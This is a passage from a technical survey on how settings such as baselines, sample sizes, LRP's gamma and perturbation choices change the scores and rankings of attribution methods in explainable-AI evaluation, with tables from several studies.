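The LIME result is the most worrying because only the random draw of samples changed. SmoothGrad maps were much more stable for the robust network, so some of the instability comes from the network rather than the explainer.

With different seeds, LIME's insertion score for a single image typically varied by 0.04 around a mean of 0.72, but these differences largely cancel in an average over 1,735 images. This probably explains much of why changing LIME's number of patches moved the study's average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed. The ratio should be far smaller for a single image. The number of patches still mattered more than the seed, which agrees with PnPXAI's liver case, where pixel grouping mattered most.

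The seed and the number of copies affect how precisely an explainer estimates a quantity, while patch width, noise level and baseline change which quantity it estimates. More computation can therefore remove differences caused by the seed, but not those caused by the baseline.

### Baselines in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients weights each feature by its distance from the baseline, as *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) explains, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution even if the model relies on it. With a black baseline, the fur in a photograph of a black cat can get almost no credit. The path from the baseline to the input can also cause problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a straight line from an all-zero baseline starts among inputs unlike the training data, where training did not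 constrain the gradients.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures the effect on ResNet-18 with 500 images. The score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | All-zero baseline | Average-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | **0.332** | 0.288 |
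| Spectral Integrated Gradients | **0.345** | 0.325 | **0.314** |

Changing the baseline nearly doubles the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients and also changes the ranking of methods. Guided Integrated Gradients, which follows a path through points with low gradients, ranks first with the average-colour baseline and last with the blurred one. Part of the gain from blurring may arise because insertion tests often also start from a blurred image.

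One remedy is to average over many baselines taken from the data, as Expected Gradients does. *FRInGe* (2026) credits this with reducing the dependence on any single baseline and improving stability. But the average measures something different from the attribution for any one baseline, and it can rank the features in an order that none of the baselines gives. For f = 3a + 2b + c at (1,1,1), a baseline of zeros gives the attribution (3, 2, 1), which ranks the features a, b, c. The baseline (1,0,0) gives (0, 2, 1), which ranks them b, c, a. The average is (1.5, 2, 1), which ranks them b, a, c.

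*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) argues that explanations should ideally be insensitive to their settings, including the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) sees an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes the question being asked explicit. The second paper has the better argument about baselines. Insensitivity to seeds and sample sizes is a reasonable demand, but a comparison with an approved loan applicant should give a different answer from a comparison with a blank form.

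If choosing a baseline means choosing which question to ask, someone who knows the subject has to choose it. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), a paper on particle physics, requires a baseline that comes from the data distribution and makes physical sense. A vector of zeros generally doesn't correspond to any physical object. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring baseline has no access to this knowledge.

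### Sample size in LIME

*S-LIME* (2021) tests LIME's sampling by explaining one prediction of a random forest on breast cancer data 100 times, with 1,000 samples per run, and asking for the five most important features each time. Only three features appear consistently. Someone who ran LIME once would get a list of five features, with no sign that two of the places on it depended partly on chance.

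LIME also has less information than its number of samples suggests. According to *Green LIME* (2025), many samples lie so far from the input that their weight is barely above zero. Running the model on them adds almost no information about how the model behaves near the input.

For text, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tests LIME on three classifiers with 1,000 to 7,000 samples, and assumes some instability even when the text is unaltered. The example configuration of o-MEGA allows 80 or 90 samples. Short posts need fewer samples than long documents, but for a 40-word post, 80 samples provide only two per coefficient.

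### Stability and class sensitivity

Smoothing is a common way to stabilize heatmaps, but it can remove information along with the noise. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies, the SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of the robust one. They warn that users could mistake two different networks for similar ones. Some of the similarity may be real, since both networks recognize the same objects.

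Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, work out what smoothing costs. For a single image, they compute an attribution for every class, scale each one to sum to 1, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of this matrix measure how strongly the explainer amplifies different combinations of outputs. Stability is 1/σ₁. Sensitivity to the class is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). Multiplying the two gives a combined score:

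√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

If every class has the same heatmap, only σ₁ is above zero and the score takes its minimum value, 1.

In LRP, a setting called γ controls the balance. The γ-rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs, so a large γ makes negative contributions almost disappear. A small network shows the effect. Let it have two hidden neurons, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and two classes with scores h₁ + h₂ = 2a and h₁ − h₂ = 2b. Class 1 depends only on a, and class 2 only on b. At the input a = 2, b = 1, LRP divides the relevance as follows:

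| γ | Class 1: share of a | Class 1: share of b | Class 2: share of a | Class 2: share of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% | 65% | 35% |
| No limit | 75% | 25% | 67% | 33% |

Both explanations are exactly right when γ = 0, but they are nearly the same when γ is large. The explanation of class 2 then gives most of the credit to a feature that has no effect on that class.

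Real networks need some γ because cancellation between positive and negative contributions produces noise. Maess and colleagues prove that one layer can inflate the total absolute relevance by at most a factor of

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive input among the layer's active neurons. If c = 0.9, the limit is 19 for γ = 0 and 5.5 for γ = 0.3, and the factors multiply from layer to layer.

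In their experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 handwritten digits (MNIST), stability rose and class sensitivity fell as they increased γ. More noise in SmoothGrad had a similar effect. They then compared the settings that different scores would select:

| Score | LRP's γ, ImageNet | LRP's γ, MNIST | SmoothGrad's noise, ImageNet | SmoothGrad's noise, MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
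| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Deletion test | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On ImageNet, γ = 0.3 scored best on the deletion test, although Maess and colleagues describe this value as stable but poor at separating classes. This is probably because the test measures the score of only one class, and deleting the main object lowers that score whether or not the heatmap shows what distinguishes the class. Maess and colleagues proposed the combined score themselves, so its disagreement with the deletion test does not by itself prove the deletion test wrong. For SmoothGrad, the least smoothing scored best on entropy, even though entropy should penalize noise. Maess and colleagues attribute this to a few very strong pixels that dominate the normalized map and hide its noise.

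Maximizing stability alone would work worse than using any of these scores. Stability keeps rising with γ and with smoothing, so the search would return the largest value in its range, and whoever set that range would in effect have chosen the explanation.

### Tuning LRP and rewriting the network

Researchers disagree about whether to tune settings on a score. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) lists optimizing explanations for specific metrics as a way to manipulate an evaluation, because the resulting explanations may not reflect how the model decides. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) avoids this by choosing settings through manual inspection of representative examples, using 64 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 32 patches for LIME. The metrics can then serve as an independent check, but people who choose by eye are likely to favour heatmaps that look plausible.

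*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) argues for tuning LRP. It first addresses a problem that no setting controls, which is that LRP follows a network's layers, so two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations. In the example above, a network that computed 2*a* in one step would assign all the relevance to *a* for any γ, while the two-layer version assigns up to a quarter of it to *b*.

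The proposed remedy, canonization, merges each batch normalization layer into a neighbouring layer. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values, and after training it is a fixed linear operation, so merging it does not change the network's outputs. On DenseNet-121, canonization raised the deletion score of one version of LRP from 0.26 to 0.33 and cut its instability under input noise from 0.63 to 0.19. On ResNet-18 the deletion score stayed at 0.30, and on EfficientNet-B0 another version's score fell from 0.29 to 0.20.

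Canonization can also change which explainer scores best on a stability objective. Excitation Backprop is equivalent to LRP restricted to positive contributions. The LRP variant in this table also ignores negative contributions in convolutional layers, but keeps them in the final, fully connected layers. Each cell gives the values before and after canonization, and lower is better throughout.

| Network | Instability, Excitation Backprop | Instability, LRP | Similarity to another class's map, Excitation Backprop | Similarity to another class's map, LRP |
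| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.22 → **0.18** | **0.19** → 0.21 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.16 → **0.14** | **0.14** → 0.15 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| DenseNet-121 | **0.57** → **0.17** | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.42 → 0.33 | **0.12** → **0.21** | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.61 → 0.65 |

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, a toolkit that picked the more stable method would choose LRP for the original network and Excitation Backprop for the rewritten one, although both versions give identical outputs. These choices depend on stability differences of only 0.01 to 0.03. On VGG-16, the toolkit would produce heatmaps that are practically the same for every class.

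Pahde and colleagues then searched for the best γ on VGG-13, an image classifier. They divided its layers into four groups and tried every combination of six γ values from 0 to 10, with and without canonization, for a total of 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. A search of 50 trials, as in PnPXAI's example, would cover less than 4% of the 1,296 configurations for either version of the network, canonized or not.

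The best configuration depended on the metric. Stability depended mainly on γ in the early layers, and the difference between classes mainly on γ in the final layers. Canonization changed which value of γ in the early layers gave the best faithfulness. The paper plots average scores for each value of γ but does not report the best configuration's overall gain or the running time, so it is hard to say whether the search was worth the time it took.

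This pattern suggests that a toolkit could partly avoid the trade-off by using different γ values across the network. A high γ in the early layers would smooth the explanation there, where it improved faithfulness, localization and compactness, while γ could stay low near the output. But Maess and colleagues applied the γ-rule only in the first three blocks of VGG-16 and still saw class sensitivity fall, so limiting smoothing to the early layers does not fully avoid the trade-off.

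### Training an explainer on insertion and deletion curves

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* trains a neural network to produce heatmaps with good insertion and deletion scores. The method, Ra-NEM, leaves the original classifier unchanged and gives its internal representations to a second network, which ranks the pixels. Each training step keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, with k chosen at random, and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or random noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for its original prediction. Because k varies, the ranking has to work for every number of pixels.

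Training used 10,000 images and testing another 1,000, so the results include a held-out check on inputs. The score is again insertion minus deletion.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ra-NEM | **0.607** | **0.468** | **0.506** | 0.395 |
| Best other method | 0.568 (RISE) | 0.440 (NEMt) | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) | **0.532** (RISE) |

RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighted by the classifier's score for each, and NEMt is an earlier trained explainer. Ra-NEM gains between 0.03 and 0.05 on three networks but comes fifth on VGG-16, even though it optimizes the same kind of score. The paper's explanation is that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts a heatmap without testing it on the image in question. Some of its lead on ResNet-50 may be luck, since five further training runs scored between 0.581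 and 0.602, all below the headline figure but still above RISE.

The gains also held for other perturbations. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.20 when the test replaced pixels with zeros, by 0.16 with noise and by 0.06 with a blur. Training had used the same three replacements, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that similar perturbations in an explainer and a metric can raise their agreement. In a stricter comparison, Ra-NEM was trained on noise alone and tested with zeros and blurring. It scored 0.465, compared with 0.468 when trained on all three, so its performance did not depend on training on the replacements used in the test.

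Other metrics mostly improved too. On ResNet-50, changing the predicted class required perturbing 17% of the image when following Ra-NEM's importance ranking, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM was also the most stable method on average across the four networks, though not on ResNet-50. However, the perturbation result comes from another removal test, and stability is weak evidence of faithfulness.

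The paper also randomizes the classifier's weights and finds that the heatmaps change almost completely, which it takes as evidence that Ra-NEM does more than outline the object. This evidence is weak because the second network reads the classifier's internal representations, and randomizing the weights scrambles them. The heatmaps would probably change even if the second network had only learned to outline objects.

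Ra-NEM's clearest advantage is speed. On ResNet-50, it takes about 0.003 seconds to produce an explanation, compared with 9.2 seconds for RISE. Training takes 700 seconds, so Ra-NEM's total time is shorter than RISE's after about 76 images. Training has to be repeated for every classifier, which makes Ra-NEM a poor choice for explaining a handful of predictions.

### Settings at which explanations stop changing

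A toolkit can choose some settings without a faithfulness score by increasing them until the explanation stops changing. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) observed that LIME might become stable with enough samples, but that nobody had said how many were enough. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines stability as statistically equal explanations from repeated runs under the same conditions. S-LIME uses the idea in a stopping rule that calculates during the run how many more samples are needed.

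This procedure works well for setting sample sizes. Random error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples, and a toolkit can stop adding them when further precision is not worth the time. The procedure also reduces the effect of chance on later comparisons of scores.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. Suppose a filter flags posts that contain exactly one of two words, and a post contains both. Removing either word changes the decision. But if LIME samples all four combinations equally often and gives them equal weight, both coefficients approach zero as the number of samples grows, because removing a word raises the output when the other word is present and lowers it when the other is absent. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant that avoids random sampling by using only training data. This variant is stable but may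 approximate the model badly where training examples are scarce.

Checking how well LIME's linear model fits would reveal the problem in the filter example, where the model explains none of the variation. But a good fit is not enough. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME kept its advantage in fit on fresh samples but did worse than a competing method on relevance in 15 of 16 benchmarks. Relevance is roughly whether an explanation holds for inputs that share the features it selects. Allowing LIME to use more features did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse.

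Choosing a setting from a range where the explanation stays the same is riskier when the setting changes what the explainer measures. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background and explained the classification by occlusion. Patches 5, 17 and 29 pixels wide all gave a blank heatmap, because none hid enough of the ball to affect the prediction. A toolkit using this approach would select a patch size from that range and report that no part of the image mattered. LRP has a similar problem in the two-class example. The shares hardly change once γ exceeds 10, but by then the explanation of class 2 gives most of the credit to the wrong feature.

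## Experiments that change the metric's settings or software

A score can change while the explanation stays the same, because every metric has its own settings. For a deletion test, someone must choose how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, and how to reduce the resulting curve to a single number. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) measure how much these choices matter by treating them as a way to cheat. Someone who wants a particular explainer to win could try the settings that published papers commonly use and report the ones that favor it. Toolkit developers who aren't trying to cheat face the same problem, because the default settings they choose may decide which explainer wins for every user.

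### Eighteen versions of one deletion test

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared LRP, Saliency and Kernel SHAP on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), small chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and photographs (ImageNet). They scored each explainer by the area under its deletion curve, where lower is better. They varied the number of pixels removed per step (14, 28 or 56 for the small images and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet), the replacement for those pixels (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blurring) and whether they normalized the attribution first, which gave 18 combinations.

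On MNIST, a different replacement is enough to change the winner:

| Explainer | Uniform noise | Blurring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. Both replacements are common in the literature, and nothing in the scores shows which one to believe.

The researchers then searched the combinations for settings that favoured each explainer over the other two. The table shows which explainer had the best score each time.

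| Images | Starting settings | Search favouring LRP | Search favouring Saliency | Search favouring Kernel SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On the X-rays, any of the three methods can rank first. The ImageNet ranking changed less, and Saliency stayed first in every search, although Kernel SHAP came within 1% of it in one.

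The raw scores changed far more than the rankings did, partly because the published areas seem to grow with the number of removal steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 14 at a time takes 56. In the MNIST search favouring Saliency, all three scores are between 2.04 and 2.06 times their starting values, which is about what doubling the steps would produce. Dividing the area by the number of steps would remove this effect.

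Normalization may have had no effect. If the study divided every attribution value by the same positive number, it removed pixels in the same order with or without normalization, so it ran nine different tests rather than 18.

### Averaging ranks over the settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. They call the result the mean resilience rank. For explainer m it is

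r_m = (1/|A|) · Σ R_m(a) / M

where A is the set of acceptable settings, the sum runs over every a in A, M is the number of explainers, and R_m(a) is the explainer's position under setting a, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. In a deletion test, a low rank is good. With three explainers, one that always comes first gets 0, one that always comes second gets 0.33, and one that always comes last gets 0.67.

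With only the two MNIST settings above, Saliency gets (0 + 1)/2 ÷ 3 = 0.17, LRP gets 0.33 and Kernel SHAP gets 0.50. Over the full set of 18, the published means are quite different:

| Explainer | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | **0.22** | 0.33 | **0.21** | **0.26** | **0.29** |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
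| Kernel SHAP | 0.37 | **0.22** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Saliency ranked first on three of the four collections at the starting settings, but it has the worst mean rank on all four. A toolkit that used the starting settings by default would have recommended Saliency for most of these images.

The ImageNet column is hard to reconcile with the searches. Saliency's mean rank above 0.33 implies that it came last more often than first, but it came first in all three searches. One possible reason is that the search added up differences in score, so it could select a setting with large gaps over one with a different winner. The paper does not discuss the conflict. At least one published figure must also be wrong, because LRP's mean rank of 0.26 on ImageNet has a standard deviation of zero, which is impossible when every rank is 0, 0.33 or 0.67. So it would be risky to conclude that rankings on large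 photographs are stable.

Ranking explanations under every combination of settings takes a lot of computation. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 448, 224 or 112 steps, depending on how many pixels are removed at each step. Each step size appears in six combinations, so evaluating one explanation under all of them takes 4,704 runs of the model, 21 times as many as the starting settings alone. A toolkit that tuned 14 explainers with 50 trials each and ranked every trial this way would need about 3.3 million runs per image. It would be more practical to search with one combination and rank only the finalists under all of them.

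The mean rank also depends on which explainers are compared, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. In an invented example, explainer A ranks above explainer B under two of three settings.

| | A and B only | With C and D added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order under setting 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Order under setting 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Order under setting 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Mean resilience rank of A | **0.17** | 0.25 |
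| Mean resilience rank of B | 0.33 | **0.17** |

A and B have the same scores in both columns, but B ranks first once two other explainers are added. This could easily happen in PnPXAI, which offers several versions of LRP whose scores are likely to rise and fall together.

Someone also has to decide which settings are acceptable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set can make manipulation easier. Replacing pixels with zero may be reasonable for photographs, but on digits with a black background it often changes nothing. Averaging over replacements is also harder to justify than averaging over step sizes, which are alternative ways of measuring roughly the same thing. Each replacement is a different baseline, so the average combines scores that measure different things.

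### One metric in four implementations

Even the name of a metric does not fix what a program computes. Le and colleagues tested this with infidelity, the metric with the most implementations among the toolkits they reviewed. As a formula, infidelity is

INFD = E[ ( I·Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

where f is the model, x the input, Φ the attribution and I a random perturbation, so that I·Φ is the predicted change in output. The formula leaves the distribution of I open. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, Gaussian perturbations test robustness to noise while sparse ones test feature removal, so each choice produces a different metric.

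Le and colleagues explained one network's classification of a single MNIST image with Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Saliency. They scored these explanations with the metric's original code and with three libraries, each at its default settings. Lower scores are better. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows where Gradient SHAP falls if a toolkit rescales the scores so that the best explainer gets 0 and the worst gets 1.

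| Software | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | Saliency | Gradient SHAP, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 0.04 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 0.0002 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 0.81 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 0.07 |

All four toolkits rank the explainers in the same order, but the gaps between the scores differ widely. Saliency's score is 216 times that of Integrated Gradients in Quantus, but only 1.3 times in Captum. Le and colleagues advise against comparing values from different toolkits, but still consider comparisons within one toolkit useful.

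That advice works for a toolkit that ranks explainers on infidelity alone, but not for one that adds infidelity to other scores, as AutoXAI does. With Quantus, Gradient SHAP would be nearly tied with Integrated Gradients on infidelity, and a small advantage in stability could put it first overall. With Captum, it would be close to the bottom on infidelity, and the same advantage would probably not be enough. The effect of the user's weights would therefore depend on which library the developers had installed.

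Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to different default perturbations, which they do not list. For example, for f = 3a + 2b + c at the input (1,1,1), an attribution of (3, 2, 2) overstates c by 1. If the metric adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature, the expected squared error is 0.01. If it sets c to zero instead, the squared error for the same attribution is 1, which is 100 times higher.

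Another likely cause is normalization. According to the documentation of Captum, the original code multiplies the predicted changes by a factor β, which is the single number that best fits them to the actual changes:

β = E[ I·Φ · ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ] / E[ (I·Φ)² ]

With this factor, the attribution (6, 4, 2) for the same linear model gets a perfect score, because its proportions are exactly right and β = 0.5 corrects its scale. Without the factor, the attribution scores badly. Captum leaves normalization off by default. The documentation of InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, describes its infidelity metric as a normalized distance, which may explain why InterpretDL's values are so close to those of the original code.

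The defaults still differ. Quantus now blacks out squares four pixels wide, draws ten samples and does not normalize. Captum has no default perturbation, so the user must write one. The documentation's example adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the version that Le and colleagues tested also lacked a default, the Captum row reflects a perturbation they supplied. Captum users are also supposed to treat slopes, such as raw gradients, differently from attributions that already include the input's value. An automatic toolkit would have to record which kind each explainer produces.

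One image is enough to prove that the values are not interchangeable, but it provides little evidence about whether rankings generally agree. Saliency ranks last in all four programs, often by a wide margin. The other two methods are close, and four programs ranking them at random would agree one time in eight. In Quantus, their values differ by 3%, and a second run might reverse their order because Gradient SHAP and the metric both involve random sampling.

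Even Saliency's last place may be weak evidence about gradients in general. The gradient is close to the best possible attribution when the noise is very small, so it should have done well on any version of the metric with such noise. Quantus's example code takes the absolute value of each gradient, which discards the direction of the effect. If the test did the same, this step would explain much of the poor result.

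### Inputs unlike the training data

The replacement matters so much because it creates inputs unlike the training data, and training did not constrain how the model responds to those inputs.

Suppose two columns of a table, a and b, hold copies of the same measurement. The models f = a + b and f = 11a − 9b then give the same output for every real record, because a = b. A deletion test with a baseline of zero breaks this equality when it sets only one of the columns to zero.

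| Model | Nothing removed | a removed | b removed | Both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f = 11a − 9b | 2 | −9 | 11 | 0 |

An attribution that ranks a above b has an ABPC of 0 on the first model and 20 on the second. Both scores are right in a sense, because the second formula treats the columns differently. But a user whose records always have a = b will never see that difference.

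With images, part of the fall in a deletion curve can also come from this strangeness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows this by including random pixel selection among the methods it compares. Removing scattered pixels isolates the remaining ones, which can by itself lower the model's output. An explainer whose top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image may therefore score well even if those pixels are unimportant.

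Picard and colleagues scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50's predictions with eleven replacements. To measure how unusual the altered images became, they calculated the distance at each step between the altered image and its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The insertion rankings were much more stable across replacements than the deletion rankings.

Picard and colleagues argue against preferring insertion, despite the agreement between its rankings. Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of replacement values, and on average 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. They suggest that explainers score well on insertion mainly by making the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, whatever the replacement. Deletion starts from the real image, and most of its score accumulates before the image stops resembling the training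 data. The insertion rankings may therefore agree because they share a flaw. The agreement was also weaker on a vision transformer.

The researchers wanted a replacement that erases information but keeps the image similar to the training data, and none of the standard replacements did both. Those that erased more of the content moved the image further from the training data. Most also failed to act as empty input, because the network usually still predicted some class with confidence when the researchers filled a whole image with the replacement.

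### Looking for a better replacement

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) address the disagreement by changing the score. Their symmetric relevance gain is the same calculation as ABPC, PnPXAI's default objective. In their tests, this score made the rankings more consistent across replacements.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test with ten replacements and twelve explainers, and the ranking still depended on the replacement. They think the earlier result looked better because it left out replacements that erase a lot of information. PnPXAI's objective may therefore be fairly stable across replacements that erase little information, but one that erases a lot can still change which explainer ranks first.

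Changing the replacement does not always change the ranking. In the ConvNeXt tests in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Ra-NEM ranked first, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third with all three replacements, although RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blurring. A reversal was unlikely because the tests compared only three explainers, whose scores were well apart to begin with. PnPXAI compares up to fourteen, many of them variants of one another, so close scores are much more likely.

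Another option is to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model. Picard and colleagues show how this can fail in the cases where an explanation is most needed. For example, a classifier might recognize huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, so the test removes the snow first, and the generative model fills the gap with snow again to match the winter scene. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. When the test removes the dog, the generative model may fill the space with more snow and strengthen the prediction. Realistic replacement works well only if the background does not matter to the classifier, and users usually want an explanation partly to find out whether it does.

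Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate replacement for each network. They adjust an image until the network's second-to-last layer outputs values close to zero, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average so that the image looks somewhat natural. This replacement erased information more effectively than the standard ones and stayed closer to the training data. It looked different for each of the nine networks they tried, so a toolkit would have to compute it again for every new model.

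This improves the two qualities the study set out to measure, but it does not show that the resulting rankings are correct. Pasting part of one image into another also disrupts the image as a whole, even when each part resembles the network's training images.

The amount of input removed can matter as well as what replaces it. Some tests for text remove each word to a degree that depends on its attribution value, not on a fixed schedule, so they erase different amounts of text for an explainer that spreads its values widely and one that concentrates them on a few words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such tests may penalize methods unfairly, and adjusts the scores for the expected loss of information. This makes comparisons between explainers fairer, though the model still receives damaged text.

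### Retraining the model

A more radical remedy is to train a model on the damaged inputs. In the best-known version, called remove and retrain, researchers delete the features an explainer ranks highest from every training and test example, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model is trained on examples with such gaps, so its accuracy no longer drops just because the inputs are unusual.

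*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, objects that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. For example, suppose the original model is f = 2a and ignores the duplicate column b. A faithful explainer ranks a first, so the test deletes a and trains a new model, which uses b instead and loses no accuracy. The test would then count a as unimportant, even though the original model used only a.

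The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If an explainer outlines a dog exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the shape. Accuracy then stays high, so the explainer scores poorly even though its outline was precise.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, note that existing evaluation strategies rank explainers in conflicting ways and can require a prohibitive amount of computation. Retraining is particularly impractical for an automatic toolkit, because a search over 14 explainers, with 50 trials each and five levels of removal, would require training 3,500 models. Retraining could at most be a final check on two or three candidates, and only where the user has the training data.

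Hsia and colleagues also discuss a proposal to add randomly masked copies of every example to the original training data. The test then uses the same model that people use, and that model has been trained to handle masked inputs. This avoids the main objection to retraining, but developers have to plan for it before they train the model. A toolkit that is given a finished network cannot apply this method without changing the network it is supposed to explain.

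### Raising the scores of unchanged text explanations

Hsia and colleagues show that a high removal score can mean little when a model treats damaged inputs differently from real ones. They used comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two metrics that o-MEGA's faithfulness score is based on. Their classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an explanation consists of the 10% of words with the highest attribution values.

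In one experiment, researchers put a second network in front of the classifier to detect whether a text is a whole review, only the highlighted words, or a review with the highlighted words missing. Whole reviews go to the classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. If the highlighted words are missing, the program sets the confidence in the original label to 0, which maximizes comprehensiveness. If the text contains only the highlighted words, it sets that confidence to 1.

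| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, ordinary classifier | Comprehensiveness, with detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | **0.38** | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | **0.89** |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Classification performance was identical in both columns. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the detector, far more than LIME's real explanations scored with the ordinary classifier. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average, mainly because the ordinary classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the highlighted words.

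The order of the three real explainers is also reversed, which shows that the ranking can depend on behaviour that users never see. However, each explainer had its own detector, so the second column doesn't compare them on a single model as a toolkit would.

The detectors' accuracy indicates how unnatural the test inputs are. On the film reviews, the detectors for the real explainers picked the right case from five options (whole reviews, plus two kinds of partial text for each of the two labels) 91% to 94% of the time. An ordinary classifier has no such detector, but it may still respond to fragments in ways unrelated to how it processes whole reviews. A fixed pass mark such as "comprehensiveness above 0.5" is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, even if nobody has tried to inflate the score.

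Using a separate evaluator seems to avoid this problem. EVAL-X is a metric for classifiers that first select some words and then predict from those words alone. It trains a second model on randomly masked texts and their true labels, then checks whether that model can predict the label from the selected words. The second model has been trained on texts with missing words, and the classifier's own behaviour on fragments no longer affects the score.

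Hsia and colleagues used word counts to get good scores on the metric without explaining the classifier's decisions. For each review, they selected the words that occur most disproportionately in training reviews with the label the classifier predicted. Given ten of these words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on whole reviews. That is within the 10% drop they allow before counting an explanation as suspect. With 50 words, the evaluator reached 91.7%. The selection used only the classifier's prediction, so a word could count as a good explanation because it is typical of positive reviews, whether or not the classifier had used it.

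## Large benchmarks of many explainers and metrics

A toolkit usually picks an explainer using one or two metrics, one model and a few inputs. Large benchmarks score the same explainers under many combinations of metric, model and data, which helps to show whether such a choice would hold if any of these changed. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 explainers and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six stability and three compactness.

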